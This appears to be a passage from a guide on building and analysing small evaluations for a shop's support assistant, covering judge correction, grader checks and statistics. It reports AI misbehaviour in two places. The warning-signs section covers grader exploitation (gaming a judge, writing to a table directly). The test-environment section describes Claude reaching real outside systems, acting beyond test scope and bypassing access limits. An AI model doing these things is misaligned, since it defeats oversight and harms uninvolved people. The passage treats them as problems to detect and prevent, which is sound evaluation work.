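*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts this correction from a 1978 method for medical screening tests. The correction assumes that the human labels are right, that the judge does better than chance (TPR and TNR add up to more than 1), and that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new answers as on the labelled ones. The share of good answers can differ between the two groups, which is useful because a team usually collects extra bad answers for labelling.

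The correction adds uncertainty because the team has only estimated the TPR and TNR. Suppose the two rates come from the 80 labels above and the judge passes 24 of the shop's 40 cases. If those cases were a random sample, the method of Lee and colleagues would give a 95% interval for the true rate of about 17% to 71%. An ordinary interval around the uncorrected 60% runs from about 45% to 74%, but it is narrower only because it leaves out the judge's errors. Running the judge on 1,000 answers would narrow the corrected interval to about 31% to 60%. Narrowing it much further would take more labels, mostly of bad answers, because they contribute about six times as much of the uncertainty here as good ones.

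Comparisons between models are more error-prone. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used a judge to compare two small models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same TPR and TNR widened the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind with an interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at telling good answers from bad ones when Gemma had written them, so the same rates didn't fit both models.

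Self-preference can cause the same failure. If a judge passes wrong answers more often when they come from its own model, its TNR is lower for that model. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the rates separately for each model. A report should include both rates with their intervals, the number of labels, whether the same labels were used for all models, and whether the pass rate is raw or corrected. If TPR + TNR − 1 is close to zero, correction won't make the result reliable, and the team should make a weaker claim.

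### What to do with only 40 cases

A team with 40 cases should use code to score answers that a fixed rule can check and have a person grade the rest. It has too few answers to validate a language model as a judge, and correcting the scores for the judge's errors would leave a confidence interval too wide to guide a release decision.

Lee and colleagues compared using a fixed number of human labels to correct a judge with using them to grade answers directly. By their formula, correcting the judge is better only if the judge is quite accurate, even when it can grade an unlimited number of answers. If its TPR and TNR are equal, both must be above about 0.85, and at 0.90 correcting the judge is better only for true pass rates between roughly 17% and 83%. For the judge with rates of 0.95 and 0.70, grading directly is always the better choice. None of the seven judges they tested on people's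 votes between chatbots was accurate enough, though one judge was on an easier benchmark.

If 25 of the shop's 40 cases have two questions that need judgement, each run requires 50 short verdicts, which take about 25 minutes at half a minute each. The support lead should grade without knowing which version of the assistant wrote the reply. The team can run a draft judge on the same answers, hide its verdicts until the lead has finished, and then read every case where the two disagree. Until the team has validated the judge, its verdicts can help decide which transcripts to read first, but they shouldn't count towards the score.

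The lead's grades can also serve as labels for validating an automated judge later. Three runs of the 25 cases would produce 75 verdicts on "clear", but answers to the same case resemble one another, so the team should also grade some answers from new conversations. Validating a judge becomes worthwhile when grading by hand limits how often the team can test. For example, running five trials per case would increase the grading time from 25 minutes to about two hours for every change to the prompt.

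## Checking the cases and graders before use

The shop now has 40 cases and a way to grade each one, but nobody knows yet whether they work. A broken case and a bad answer from the assistant both appear in the results as failed trials. The team can find many of the broken cases with four checks, the first two of which don't need the assistant.

### Running the reference solutions

For each case, a short script can reset the database, carry out the reference solution's actions, submit its reply and run the graders. All 40 solutions should pass. If one fails, the fault is in the case, the grader or the test environment.

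Suppose the solution to the coffee-machine case fails. It hands order 5512 to staff and sends the right reply, but the check that the `orders` table is unchanged finds a changed row. The shop's handoff tool stamps each order with the time of the last contact, so no assistant could have passed. The team rewrites the check to compare only the columns that matter, such as the order's status and address.

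One solution tests only one way to pass, so if a case allows several right answers, the team should write a second solution as different from the first as the policy permits, such as a replacement instead of a refund. The team should also write a solution for amounts exactly on a limit. The assistant may refund up to $100, so a valid $100 refund should pass, but it will fail if someone has coded the rule as "less than 100".

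### Giving the graders bad answers

A grader that passed every answer would also pass all 40 reference solutions, so the team also tests the grader on wrong answers. They make each wrong answer by introducing one error into a correct solution. The coffee-machine case has five checks, so it needs at least five wrong answers.

| What the wrong answer does | Check that should fail |
|---|---|
| Hands over order 5498 instead of 5512 | One new handoff, for order 5512 |
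| Hands over the right order but also refunds $100 | No new refunds |
| Hands over the right order but also cancels it | No changes to the order |
| Hands over the order and replies, "Thanks, I've made a note of this" | The customer learns that staff will decide |
| Replies, "A colleague will decide, but you'll get your $140" | No promise of the money |

Each wrong answer used to test the checks should fail only one of them. If the assistant paid the $140, cancelled the order and sent no reply, the trial would fail even if only one check worked, so it wouldn't show whether the others did.

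Most of the shop's cases share the same few checks, so the team doesn't need to write five wrong answers for each of the 40 cases, or 200 in total. It can test each kind of check with wrong answers once and spend any remaining time on refunds.

Empty and evasive answers take less work, because a script can send the same ones to every case. One dummy assistant does nothing, and another always replies, "Thank you for getting in touch, we take this very seriously." Both should fail all 40 cases, and any case that either one passes needs another check. The agent that passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks with empty responses was a dummy of this kind.

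A third dummy, which hands every conversation to staff, should pass some cases, including the one about the coffee machine. Its total is a useful minimum for judging the real assistant. If the dummy passes 11 of the 40 cases and the real assistant passes 15, the assistant is only slightly better than a contact form that forwards every message to staff.

### Two people judging the same answers

For the next check, two of the support staff judge one early answer from the assistant to each of the 40 cases. They work separately and mark each answer as a pass or a fail. These are their invented results:

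| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 24 | 3 | 27 |
| **A fails** | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| **Total** | 27 | 13 | 40 |

The two reviewers agree on 34 of the 40 answers, or 85%, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Each reviewer passes 27 answers, which is 67.5%. If they assigned the same numbers of passes and fails at random, both would pass an answer 0.675 × 0.675 = 45.6% of the time and both would fail it 0.325 × 0.325 = 10.6% of the time, so they would agree on about 56% of the answers.

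Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, discounts this chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here that is (0.85 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.66. The top of the fraction is how far these two reviewers' agreement exceeded chance, and the bottom is the most it could have exceeded chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

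The correction matters most when nearly every answer passes. If the reviewers had both passed 33 answers, both failed 1 and disagreed on the other 6, with each failing 3, they would still have agreed 85% of the time. But chance agreement would have been 82%, and kappa only 0.17. They would have agreed on only one of the seven answers that at least one of them failed.

On Landis and Koch's widely used 1977 scale, a kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", but they admitted that their cut-offs were arbitrary. With 40 answers, this kappa also has a rough 95% interval of about 0.4 to 0.9. The team will learn more from the six disagreements than from kappa. Until the team settles them, the assistant's pass rate on these answers could be from 60% (24 of 40) to 75% (30 of 40).

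It helps to check first which reviewer passed each disputed case. Reviewer A passed three of the six and reviewer B passed the other three, so neither is stricter overall, and the disagreements probably come from particular cases or the wording of the rubric. If A had passed all six, kappa would have been almost the same, at 0.67, but the likely cause would be that B has a higher standard, and one conversation might resolve the difference.

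For each disputed verdict, each reviewer then writes down the rule they applied and the part of the transcript they relied on. Two of the six disagreements might be slips. Three might depend on whether "soon" counts as telling a customer what will happen next, so the rubric needs a line about vague times. The last might concern a return that the policy doesn't cover, and that case stays out of the score until the person responsible for refunds decides.

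If the reviewers discuss the six answers and then judge them again, they will agree, but that is little evidence that the new rubric works. They should test it on about 20 new answers instead. The agreement figure for the old rubric is still 0.66.

### Reading every transcript

Finally, the team runs the assistant once on each case and reads all 40 transcripts, which takes two hours at three minutes each. Anthropic doesn't take an evaluation score at face value until someone has looked into the details and read some transcripts.

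The reader should check passes as carefully as failures. Developers will probably complain about failures they think are unfair, but nobody complains about a pass. If the team investigates only the failures, nearly every correction will raise the score.

For example, the case "Where is my order?" might pass because the reply gives the expected date, 12 June, even though the transcript shows that the assistant never opened the order database. It copied the date from a sample reply in its instructions, so it would give the next customer the same date.

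Transcripts can also show which mistakes led to a score. The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton, describes using a language model to check τ-bench transcripts against a list of rules and quote the evidence for each violation. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in every model, which the accuracy scores alone didn't show.

Five trials per case would produce 200 transcripts, or about ten hours of reading. Software that searches transcripts with a language model can reduce the reading time, and is often called a scanner. CAISI, the AI centre at NIST, has used such tools to find and fix cheating in its own evaluations, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

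Scanners also make mistakes. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) warns that they sometimes report content clearly not in the transcript, and advises requiring them to cite the relevant lines. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) used scanners to find several flaws in well-known benchmarks, including some that random reading would probably have missed. But their performance varied with the benchmark, the kind of flaw and the model doing the scanning, so the study recommends using them to supplement human review. With 200 transcripts, a person could read one trial of every case, all trials of any case with mixed results, and whatever the scanner flags.

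### What faulty cases did to published scores

Large benchmarks have had the same kinds of fault, and some of the effects were big.

Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% after the grading was corrected and the model moved to a less restrictive scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and passes it the results. Besides the grader that rejected correctly rounded numbers, Anthropic found ambiguous instructions and tasks with random results that nobody could reproduce exactly. Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's creators, reported in December 2025 that the new scaffold alone raised the score to 78%, about two thirds of the gain, and that corrected grading accounted for the rest. This is a reason for the shop to test the assistant inside the same software that customers will use.

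In METR's tasks, agents had to exceed the score that the instructions told them to reach, a fault that was easier to miss. Anthropic gives no figure for the effect. A reference solution that got exactly the stated score would have exposed the fault at once, as a $100 refund would in the shop's case.

SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems graded by each project's own tests, has gone through two large audits. For the first, in 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the problems. They flagged 38.3% for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the reviewed problems and released 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original.

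Faults remained even after that. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because one of its models did not solve them consistently. Engineers found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Most often, the tests required code details that the description didn't specify, or checked for features it didn't mention. The 59.4% rate applies only to these difficult problems, but 82 faulty problems are enough to make at least 16% of the whole set faulty.

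By then, leading models were scoring around 80%, so many of their remaining failures may have been caused by flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI also found that models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. It stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. The set is still useful as a record of progress up to 2025, but small differences between current models' scores mean very little.

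### Four warning signs

**No trial ever passes.** Anthropic says that when one of the strongest models fails a case on every one of many trials, the case is usually broken. Five failures are weaker evidence, because an assistant that handles a case correctly 30% of the time will still fail all five trials about 17% of the time. The team should rerun the reference solution and then compare the failures. If the assistant did the same sensible thing in all five trials, the case is probably broken. Five different mistakes suggest that the case is just hard, and it should stay in the set.

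**Every trial passes.** The case may be easy, which is fine for a regression case, or its checks may be unable to fail. The wrong answers from the second check will usually show which is true. The team can also remove information the assistant needs. For example, if the team deletes the order from the test database and the reply still gives 12 June, the date is coming from somewhere else.

**Failures look unfair.** A reader should be able to see what the assistant got wrong and why. If the reader keeps wanting to defend the assistant, the expected behaviour may be too narrow. Unfair failures can also distort other measurements. For example, an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. The Princeton researchers studied whether agents could tell when they were likely to fail, and nearly all the agents did better once the researchers removed tasks with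 known grading errors.

**The assistant could pass without doing the job.** This is called grader exploitation, or reward hacking when it happens in training. If code searches the shop's replies for "12 June", an assistant could pass by listing every date that week. If a model judges clarity, a reply might sway its judgment by ending with "This message clearly explains what happens next". An assistant that can write to the database might add a row to `handoffs` directly instead of using the tool that alerts staff. The check would pass, but staff wouldn't know the customer was waiting.

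Some unexpected passes are good solutions. The team can check by asking whether the shop would be happy for the assistant to do the same with a real customer. If not, the team should fix the grader and rescore the stored transcripts of earlier versions, as it would after changing a rubric.

### Keeping the test environment closed

The team should check that the database resets properly between trials by comparing it with the saved copy after a reset. Files, cached data and memory can also carry over between trials. If ten trials fail because the test machine ran out of memory, that is one fault, and counting it as ten failures by the assistant would be misleading.

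The assistant must also have no access to the answers. The shop's case file contains the expected behaviour and a reference solution for each case, and the assistant can search the shop's documents. If somebody saves the case file in the same folder as the refund policy, the assistant may find it. To detect this, the team can put an odd phrase, such as "purple lighthouse", in every reference solution and search the transcripts for it after each run.

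The most serious danger is that a test will touch live systems, where it can harm people who have nothing to do with it. The shop's refund tool has to use a test payment account, its handoffs mustn't reach staff on duty, and its emails must go to invented addresses.

Anthropic had a series of such problems in 2026. The worst involved cybersecurity tests, in which models try to break into simulated systems. These tests run without some of the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

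Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a group of transcripts in which the model had internet access, and the fourth incident was among them. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts and found no further incidents as severe as the four.

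In a separate set of tests, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

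A shop has little reason to run tests like those. The actions in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) are closer to what an ordinary agent might do. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House on those cases and notified each agency, but chose not to name the organisations involved. It says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents.

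After the October findings, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It had already made other changes in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also searched transcripts from recent tests and found configuration mistakes that models had used, though no outside systems were compromised as a result.

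The shop should block outgoing connections at the network level, because saying in the prompt that the test is offline doesn't cut the connection, but it doesn't need a classifier for 40 cases. Before the first run, and after any change to the setup, someone should try to open a public website from inside the test environment and confirm that the attempt fails. If the assistant normally gets delivery dates from a courier's website, the team can save some real responses and have a stand-in tool return them. Saved responses are a little less realistic, since the courier's site will change, but they keep the results repeatable.

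### What NIST's draft on benchmarks recommends

NIST published a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2) on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary, voluntary guidance, mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

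Its Practice 2.4, which covers debugging an evaluation and common bugs, is the closest to the shop's four checks. According to the Princeton researchers' comment, other parts of the draft discuss how many trials to run per case, suggest reporting results for individual cases as well as totals, and describe releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The researchers asked NIST to go further by making repeated trials a basic requirement (they use five per task) and warning that faulty cases can distort measures of reliability more than they distort accuracy.

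Comments on AI 800-2 closed on 31 March, and NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version since. Anyone who cites it in a contract or release policy should call it a draft and give its date. It covers only automated benchmarks, so it doesn't apply to the replies that the shop's support lead grades by hand.

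## What results on a few dozen cases can show

The shop's team now runs two versions of the assistant's prompt on its 40 cases. In this invented example, version 1 passes 26 cases (65%) and version 2 passes 33 (82.5%), a gain of 17.5 points. The team has to work out how much of that gain could be due to chance, because the assistant's answers vary from run to run and a different 40 cases would have produced different totals.

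### The range around one pass rate

Suppose for now that the 40 cases are a random sample from a large supply of similar cases, and that each version has a true pass rate on that supply. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over repeated samples, would produce ranges containing the true rate 95% of the time.

The usual method takes the observed pass rate *p* on *n* cases and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell-shaped (normal) curve. On a small set, the method gives obviously wrong intervals when all or nearly all cases pass. If an assistant passes 38 of 40 cases, the interval extends to almost 102%. If it passes all 40, the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that the assistant is certain never to fail.

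Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested the usual 95% interval on simulated results, where they knew the true pass rate. They drew 100 true pass rates at random between 0 and 100%, and for each one generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 cases). Even with 100 cases, the interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it came close to 95% only on large sets. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the same set of results, also fell short of 95%.

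Coverage can be much worse for a good assistant. If the true pass rate is 95%, direct calculation shows that the usual interval from 40 cases contains it only about 87% of the time. This is mainly because the assistant passes all 40 cases about 13% of the time, and the interval then has zero width.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two replacements. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, is

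(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The usual method estimates the amount of chance variation from the observed rate. Wilson's method goes through the possible true rates, works out how much results would vary under each one, and keeps those that make the observed result unsurprising. For version 1, the formula gives 0.637 ± 0.142, or about 50% to 78%. For version 2, it gives about 68% to 91%. A perfect 40 out of 40 would give 91% to 100%. For a true rate of 95% and 40 cases, the Wilson interval contains the truth about 95% of the time, as it should.

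The other replacement is a Bayesian interval, which treats every true pass rate as equally likely before the test and updates on the results. This gives a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + passes and 1 + failures. For version 1, this is Beta(27, 15), and the middle 95% of the distribution runs from 49% to 78%. For version 2, it is Beta(34, 8), and the middle 95% runs from 68% to 91%. The two methods give nearly the same intervals here, and SciPy, a free Python library, can calculate either in a line or two of code.

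### Comparing two versions case by case

The team should compare the two versions case by case, because both were tested on the same 40 cases. A hard case tends to lower both scores and an easy one tends to raise both, but comparing two separate intervals ignores this. The overlap between the intervals, from 68% to 78%, is therefore not enough to conclude that the test found no difference.

| | Version 2 passes | Version 2 fails | Total |
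|---|---|---|---|
| **Version 1 passes** | 24 | 2 | 26 |
| **Version 1 fails** | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| **Total** | 33 | 7 | 40 |

Version 2 fixed 9 cases and broke 2. The other 29 came out the same both times, so they don't help show which version is better.

If the versions were equally good, each of the 11 changed cases would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like the toss of a fair coin. Eleven tosses can fall in 2,048 ways. Of these, 55 give nine heads, 11 give ten and 1 gives eleven, a total of 67. A result this lopsided in favour of version 1 would have been just as surprising, so the 67 ways of getting at least nine tails count too. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 9 to 2 is therefore 134 in 2,048, or about 0.065. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, and 0.065 is its p-value.

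Suppose instead that version 2 had fixed 7 cases and broken none. It would still pass 33, but seven tosses of a fair coin all land the same way in only 2 of 128 sequences, which gives a p-value of 0.016. Because the evidence can be quite different when the totals are the same, the team has to keep the result of every case. At least six cases have to change before this test can give a p-value under 0.05, the conventional threshold, since even five fixes and no breaks give 0.0625.

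Near the significance threshold, whether a result counts as significant can depend on which version of the test is used. A common large-sample approximation to McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.035 for the 9-to-2 split. This also happens on big benchmarks. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compares two models that are 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions, where the approximation gives 0.049 and the exact test 0.054. The exact test is slightly too cautious. In simulations with 500 cases, it typically detected a real difference 76% of the time, against 79% for the approximation. With only 11 changed cases, the exact test is still the safer choice, provided the team chooses it before seeing the results.

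A p-value of 0.065 doesn't show that the versions are equally good. For small sets, Bowyer and colleagues suggest a more direct figure, the probability that one version has the higher true rate. Using the two Beta distributions, and ignoring that both versions were tested on the same cases, that probability is about 96% for version 2. If version 2 costs no more to run, adopting it is a reasonable bet. The team should first read the two cases it broke, because an error such as a refund to the wrong customer would outweigh the nine fixes.

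The coin-toss argument also assumes that the cases change independently. If five of the nine fixes are variants of one question about postage, a single new line in the prompt may have fixed all five, so the evidence is closer to five independent fixes than to nine. Kotawala found that confirming one gap between two models on MMLU-Pro, a large public test, seemed to take only 432 questions. Accounting for the clustering of results by school subject raised the number to 13,621, because the gap came mostly from particular subjects.

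### How many cases a comparison needs

Before running a comparison, a team can estimate how many cases would reveal the gain it cares about. In the form that Kotawala gives for tests on shared cases, the number is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / *g*²

where *g* is the gain in the pass rate. The 1.96 sets the 5% threshold, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size, known as 80% power. To find the variance, score each fixed case as +1, each broken case as −1 and the rest as 0. The average score is the gain *g*. The average squared score is the share of cases that change, *c*. The variance is therefore *c* − *g*², and the formula becomes

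*n* = 7.85 × (*c* − *g*²) / *g*²

In the examples below, the new version always breaks 5% of cases.

| Gain in pass rate | Cases that change | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 15% | about 460 |
| 10 points | 20% | about 150 |
| 20 points | 30% | about 51 |
| 30 points | 40% | about 27 |

Halving the gain roughly triples the number of cases needed. The figure in the top row is also within the 400 to 600 cases that Commey suggests for a five-point difference.

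The formula relies on a normal approximation, so it underestimates how many cases are needed when that number is small. With 27 cases and the exact test, the chance of detecting the 30-point gain is about 65%, not 80%. With the shop's 40 cases, the chance is about 86% for the 30-point gain but only about 17% for the 10-point gain, so the set is good for finding big improvements but poor for confirming modest ones.

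Testing both versions on the same cases greatly reduces the number of cases needed. In 40 comparisons between open models, Kotawala found that a formula for separate samples typically gave a required number of questions 2.15 times as high as the paired formula did. However, some popular calculators, including G\*Power, return a figure for separate samples, and a user who then applies the standard textbook reduction for pairing gets about half the right number. In Kotawala's example, the user would get 515 cases instead of 1,028.

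Even public benchmarks often have too few cases to support their rankings. In the same 40 comparisons, 11 gaps were too small for their benchmark to detect reliably, including all seven gaps of two points or less. Every gap above five points was large enough. The models were all small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but the same arithmetic applies to any model whose answers a test marks right or wrong.

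The gain in the formula should be the smallest one that would change the team's decision. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns against calculating the test's power afterwards from the observed gain, because the result adds little to the p-value.

### Variation between cases and between trials

So far, each case has had one trial. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the chance error in such a test into prediction noise, which comes from the model answering the same question differently each time, and data noise, which comes from the particular questions the team happened to use. More trials reduce prediction noise but not data noise, because repeating the same 40 cases doesn't show how the assistant would do on other cases.

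For this reason, 40 cases tried five times each are not 200 cases. Suppose version 1 always passes 20 of the cases, passes another 12 half the time and never passes the last 8. It would pass 26 of 40 on average. The variance of the measured pass rate is

(variance between cases + variance within cases / trials per case) / number of cases

Here the variance between cases is 0.1525 and the variance within them is 0.075. The usual approximation gives these margins of error at 95% confidence:

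| Design | Margin |
|---|---|
| 40 cases, one trial each | ± 14.8 points |
| 40 cases, five trials each | ± 12.7 points |
| 200 cases, one trial each | ± 6.6 points |

Running each case five times makes the estimate about as precise as running 54 cases once each. Entering 130 passes out of 200 into the Wilson formula would give a range of 58% to 71%, which is about half as wide as it should be.

Repeated trials help much more when the team only wants to know how the assistant does on these 40 cases. Data noise no longer matters, and five trials reduce the margin from 8.5 points to 3.8. In AI 800-3, the statistical report that the shop's team came across when dividing up its cases, accuracy on a fixed set of questions is called benchmark accuracy, and accuracy on the wider population of questions is called generalized accuracy. According to NIST's *New Report*, the simple formula, which divides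 the standard deviation by √*n*, gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. A difference between two models can therefore be clear on the fixed questions but not on the wider population.

AI 800-3 also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each system's ability. NIST fitted them to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The mixed models required more assumptions but usually gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. They also separated variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For example, a group of language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, but answered individual questions about tables more consistently than individual questions about logic. A team with one assistant and 40 cases has little data for fitting a mixed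 model and can average the trials within each case instead.

To compare two versions this way, the team averages each case's five trials under each version and subtracts one average from the other, which leaves 40 differences to analyse. McNemar's test no longer fits, because it needs a pass or fail for each case and a case can now score 0.6. Kotawala recommends a paired bootstrap for such scores, but tested it on sets of 500. Bowyer and colleagues found bootstrap intervals too narrow on small sets, so a borderline result from 40 differences is somewhat suspect.

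Repetition can also make an apparent gain disappear. In one of Jarmak's tests, one setup of a coding agent beat another by 0.054 on a family of five tasks, mostly because of a 0.300 lead on one task. Over three runs of each setup, the overall lead fell to 0.0035, with an interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074. The two setups now scored the same on that one task, and the original gap had come from one unusually low score.

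### Passing once and passing every time

Jarmak distinguishes three figures that a team can report when it runs several trials per case. The first, pass@1, is the pass rate when the system gets one try at each case. The second, pass@*k*, is the chance that it passes a case at least once in *k* tries, and the third, pass^*k*, is the chance that it passes all *k* times.

If the assistant passes a case 75% of the time, the chance that it passes three trials in a row is 0.75³, or 42%. The chance that it passes at least one of three is 1 − 0.25³, or 98%. The 98% figure may be the relevant one for a coding tool that can try several solutions and keep one that passes the project's tests. The shop needs the 42% figure, because each customer who asks for a refund gets only one attempt and isn't helped by a good answer to another customer.

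The team has to calculate these figures for each case and then average them, rather than cube the overall pass rate. If the assistant always passes half the cases and has a 50% chance of passing each of the others on any run, its overall pass rate is 75%, but its pass^3 is 56%, the average of 100% and 12.5%. If it always passed 30 of the 40 cases and always failed the other 10, both pass@3 and pass^3 would be 75%.

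Five trials per case are enough for a rough estimate of the chance that the model passes a case three times out of three. If it passes four of the five trials, four of the ten possible sets of three trials contain only passes, so the estimate for that case is 40%. The estimate for a single case is very uncertain, but the average over 40 cases is less so.

### Identical runs with different results

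Published comparisons of agents often rest on one to three runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) measured how misleading such comparisons can be. They gave coding agents a working program that predicts which US flights will leave late and asked them to improve it. They then scored each program on a million flights the agents never saw, using AUC, the probability that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one.

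The main experiment combined three agents with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times under fixed settings, for 312 runs. After the researchers excluded ten runs that broke the rules on data, the average scores of the best and worst pairings differed by 0.0095. Scores within a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107, so two runs of the same agent and model could easily differ by more than those two averages did.

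In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's comparisons of two agents on the same model, the weaker agent scored higher in 28% to 44% of all possible draws of three runs each. Reliably detecting the largest gap between agents on a given model would have taken roughly 39 runs per agent on one model and 113 on another. Over about 150 runs of each model, a larger model scored 0.0091 higher on average than a smaller one, a difference far too big to be chance. With only one run of each, the smaller model would still have scored higher 28% of the time.

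The ten excluded runs included the seven with the highest scores. Some of the excluded runs had trained on data that the rules reserved for evaluation. A team that looked only at the top score would probably have picked an excluded run, which is another reason to read the transcripts of passes.

The study covers a single task with a continuous score, so its run counts don't apply to a support assistant with pass/fail cases. The researchers also chose the gaps they used for the run counts after seeing the data. On flights from a later year, the spread between pairings shrank to 0.0021 and the typical standard deviation to 0.0060. The basic finding held, but the sizes all changed.

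Pass rates over many tasks also vary from run to run. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite an experiment by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, who ran six agent setups ten times each, at two temperatures, on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was used. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, but setting it to zero did not remove the variation. Averaging over 40 cases removes much less of this variation than averaging over 500. In the example with 12 unpredictable cases, scores from complete runs of the shop's set would have a standard deviation of 4.3 points, or nearly two cases.

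### When nothing fails

Suppose the team draws 30 refund requests at random from its logs and the assistant makes no wrong payment on any of them. The true rate of wrong payments could still be almost 10%. The reasoning is the same as for spotting rare failures in transcripts, worked backwards. If the assistant got a share *f* of requests wrong, it would get through 30 without an error with probability (1 − *f*)³⁰. That probability falls to 5% when

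*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

A model with a failure rate of 9.5% would have no failures in 30 cases about one time in twenty, and a model with a lower rate would do so more often. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of this upper limit, which is 10% for 30 cases. Commey's results include several scores of 0 out of 30, with Wilson intervals that reach 11.4%. This is slightly higher than 9.5% because a Wilson interval allows for error in both directions, while the 9.5% is only an upper limit.

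At an error rate of 9.5%, a shop with 250 refund requests a month would make about 24 wrong payments. The test can't rule this out, though the clean result doesn't mean it's likely.

| Cases with no failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The top row matters to the shop because its set has only 9 refund cases where the assistant should not pay. If the assistant passes all 9, the team has learned that it doesn't usually pay when it shouldn't, but this falls far short of showing that it never does. Repeating those 9 cases five times doesn't produce 45 independent tests. For a failure the shop can't accept at all, a spending limit in the refund software is more useful than several hundred extra cases.

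### Two tests on real results

In Commey's prompt experiment, the generic rules cut Qwen 2.5's passes on cited answers from 26 out of 30 to 9. Chance is unlikely to explain this drop, because the Wilson intervals for the pass rate are 70% to 95% before the change and 17% to 48% after it, and they don't overlap.

McNemar's test normally requires knowing which cases changed, but here the totals are enough. Only 4 cases had failed before, so the new prompt fixed at most 4 and broke at most 21. Even this least favourable split gives a p-value of about 0.0009. By the same reasoning, the improvement on data extraction, from 4 passes to 22, gives a p-value of at most about 0.0005.

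Thirty cases were not enough to confirm the smaller changes. With the same rules, Llama 3, the other model, went from 19 passes to 22 on the cited answers. The p-value for that change is at least 0.25, however many individual cases changed result. Commey also tried extra guidance written to avoid conflicting with the task, and Llama 3 fell from 19 passes to 16. That drop is a warning sign worth checking with more cases, but it could easily be chance.

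These p-values also assume that the 30 cases are independent, but half of the cited-answer cases were variants made from templates, so some probably failed together. The grading code looked for citation marks and expected words, so part of Qwen's sharp drop may come from correct answers that lacked a citation.

Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, asked how much of a finished benchmark a team could have skipped. Huang revealed public results for individual tasks in random order, up to 2,000 times per pair of agents. At each point, a statistical rule either identified which agent was ahead or left the comparison unresolved. A partial run counted as sufficient if it contradicted the full benchmark no more than 5% of the time in either direction, covered every group of tasks in roughly the right proportion, and left at most a quarter of comparisons unresolved.

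| Benchmark | Tasks in the full set | Share needed | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 585 | 15% | about 88 |
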